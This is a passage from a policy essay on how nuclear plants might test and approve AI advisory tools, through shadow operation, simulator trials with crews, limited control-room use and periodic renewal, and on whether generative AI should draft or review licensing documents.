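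This review can reveal problems that don't appear in tidy records. At the meeting Iyengar introduced, the supplier Curtiss-Wright described a power plant where the control system showed an oil pump as running after it had stopped without an alarm. The clue was a rising oil temperature. An assistant that relied on the pump's displayed status would have looked elsewhere for the cause.

Shadow operation provides little evidence about rare mistakes. If the plant has 40 suitable faults in a year and the assistant makes no dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. Ten plants running the same version could together bring that upper limit below 1 per cent, but this would be an average across the plants, and the assistant might still do badly at one of them.

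#### Simulator trials with crews

Licensed crews should next use the assistant in the plant's training simulator. Some of its advice should be deliberately wrong, and the crews shouldn't know which. Other crews should handle the same faults without it. The trials should also include an event in which the assistant stops working halfway through.

Suppose 12 crews each receive two pieces of bad advice. If they miss no more than 7 of the 24, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below one half. That assumes the results are independent, which is doubtful, because a crew that has caught one mistake will be more suspicious afterwards. The plant would probably need crews from other sites to get enough results.

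If the crews fail because the display hides the evidence, the display can be redesigned and tested again. If they do worse even with a good display, the assistant should remain a tool for the engineers, who have time to check its output.

#### Limited use

Operators use the assistant in one control room, on day shifts, for the faults on the written list. They enter their own diagnosis of each fault before the assistant shows one. An engineer in another room also diagnoses each fault without seeing the assistant's answer.

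ONR recommends stricter controls at first, while people are still learning how reliable the AI is, and allows a plant to relax them when experience shows they are unnecessary. It is hard to decide how much experience is enough. Six quiet months might include only 20 faults, so managers should set a number of faults in advance instead of a date. They should also be ready to keep the second engineer permanently.

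#### Periodic renewal

Approval lapses after two years unless the plant renews it. The expiry date makes someone produce evidence even when nothing seems to have changed. Without one, slow drift could go unnoticed, or the software could remain in use after everyone who understood its limits had left.

A change may require going back to an earlier review, but needn't restart the whole sequence. A new language model would go back to the off-line test and then through all the later reviews. A new type of pump would need an off-line test on that pump and a period of shadow operation. If the vendor only changes how the screen displays answers, the plant could go straight to the simulator.

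#### Is the sequence too slow?

The six gates could easily take three years, and the vendor would probably have released several better models by then. The delay would also make the plant less safe if the assistant would have helped crews find faults sooner. These objections are serious, but they apply mainly to control-room advice. A tool for finding training manuals would need only written limits and a short test. The engineers could also keep using newer versions at their desks while the control-room version went through the gates.

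A plant could save time by running shadow operation and simulator trials in parallel, since neither affects the reactor. It should still do both, because it needs to see how people respond to bad advice in the simulator as well as how the software responds to the plant's real data in shadow operation.

### Who should write the guidance?

Companies have good arguments for the industry-led approach that Dennis mentioned as an alternative to NRC guidance. They know their products and can revise a test method faster than a regulator. They already write many of the technical standards that the NRC later endorses. Iyengar proposed speeding up these endorsements, in some cases by issuing a regulatory guide without first inviting comments.

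The objection is that the companies would be setting the standard for products they want to sell or use. For example, a vendor might reasonably propose measuring overall accuracy, although the share of dangerous faults missed would be much more useful to a plant. Skipping the comments would also remove one of the few chances for outsiders to point out this weakness.

ONR's project depended on a government grant, and ONR found that such grants may not arrive when the industry needs them. It is now considering industry funding, as well as trials that companies organise themselves and invite regulators to contribute to. These trials could produce good evidence, but a company might be less willing to publish a bad result.

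Industry groups could write the test methods and share information about past events, while the NRC could set the pass marks and require companies to report failed tests as well as successful ones. In Britain, ONR notes that a plant may delegate some of the work to suppliers but remains legally accountable for safety.

### Should local bodies hear in advance?

The Diablo Canyon safety committee learned of the plant's first AI tool from the press. None of the federal rules discussed above would require PG&E to tell the committee about another.

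Early notice would let people who know the plant ask questions while changes are still easy to make. The committee still couldn't block a tool. Notice would also help public trust, since residents are more likely to believe a favourable finding from a committee that saw the plan beforehand.

Utilities have reasons to be careful about what they disclose. Details of computer connections could help an attacker, vendors have trade secrets, and a notice for every software update would make the important ones harder to spot. A plant could avoid most of these problems by sending the committee the tool's written limits of use, a short document, without technical details, whenever the tool was about to move from desk work to shadow operation or from shadow operation to the control room. The committee would then receive only a few notices per tool, at the points where the risk changes.

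### AI that writes or reviews the safety documents

The review before each step depends on documents that people have thought through. Companies and government agencies are now trying out AI to write and review these documents, and critics want to stop part of this.

In the best-known American trial, the Energy Department used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. A team normally takes four to six weeks to do the same work, according to FedScoop. The startup Everstar, Microsoft, two national laboratories and the NRC took part. Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary at the department, said the method could "transform how industry prepares its regulatory submissions" while upholding safety standards.

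The result shows that AI can produce a long draft quickly. The draft was probably only part of a full application, since PG&E's renewal application for Diablo Canyon ran to about 3,000 pages. FedScoop doesn't report how many errors the draft contained or how long experts spent checking it. At ten minutes a page, carefully checking its 208 pages would take about 35 hours, so the saving would still be large, but the job would take much longer than a day.

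Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf oppose this use of AI. Guerra has worked on safety cases for more than 20 years, and ONR cites a 2004 paper she co-wrote. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn of the risks of using generative AI for licensing and of oversimplifying the process.

In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra, who supports nuclear energy, argues that it is safe because of the time people spend on licensing and on learning from what went wrong. On this view, the weeks spent writing an application are partly a safety check. Explaining why a pump will survive an earthquake may lead an engineer to discover that it won't, and an engineer who receives a finished explanation has less reason to work through the problem.

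AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls on the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting where safety is at stake. It cites research on the technology's false statements and its tendency to overgeneralise scientific conclusions. Overgeneralising could be especially hard to spot. If a test showed that a seal survived 300 degrees for one hour, a draft might omit the time limit and state only that the seal "withstands 300 degrees", which would still match the temperature in the test report.

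Officials reply that experts stay involved. FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that staff are "always validating, always looking at the outputs". The agency has also been cautious with its own tools. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, bases its answers on NRC documents, and most of its other uses of AI were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Basia Sall, the chief data officer, said that going too fast would have set the agency back.

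Expert review works only if the experts catch the mistakes, and they may catch fewer when both the applicant and the NRC use AI. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious omission. If the applicant's engineer and the NRC's reviewer each independently catch 80 per cent of these, 4 applications in 1,000 get through with the omission. If both rely on AI and each catch only half, 25 get through. If their tools also miss the same omissions, so that the reviewer catches nothing the engineer missed, 50 get through. These numbers are invented, but they show why an applicant and a regulator shouldn't depend on the same model.

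Reviewers may also lose the skill to notice what is missing. According to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), AI could deskill regulators as well as plant staff.

A complete ban on AI would probably go too far. Software that finds two chapters with different values for the same pump would help a reviewer, and an expert could confirm the contradiction in minutes. The case for a ban is much stronger when AI writes the safety argument itself, because perhaps nobody has reasoned it through. A workable rule could allow AI to search and compare documents but require a named engineer to write the argument and defend it without the software. Applicants would also have to disclose which parts AI had drafted.

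Supporters of AI drafting could test their reply by putting 20 known errors, including some missing conditions, into a draft like the Energy Department's and giving it to experts who hadn't seen the original analysis. The number of errors the experts found would be much better evidence than the number of days saved.
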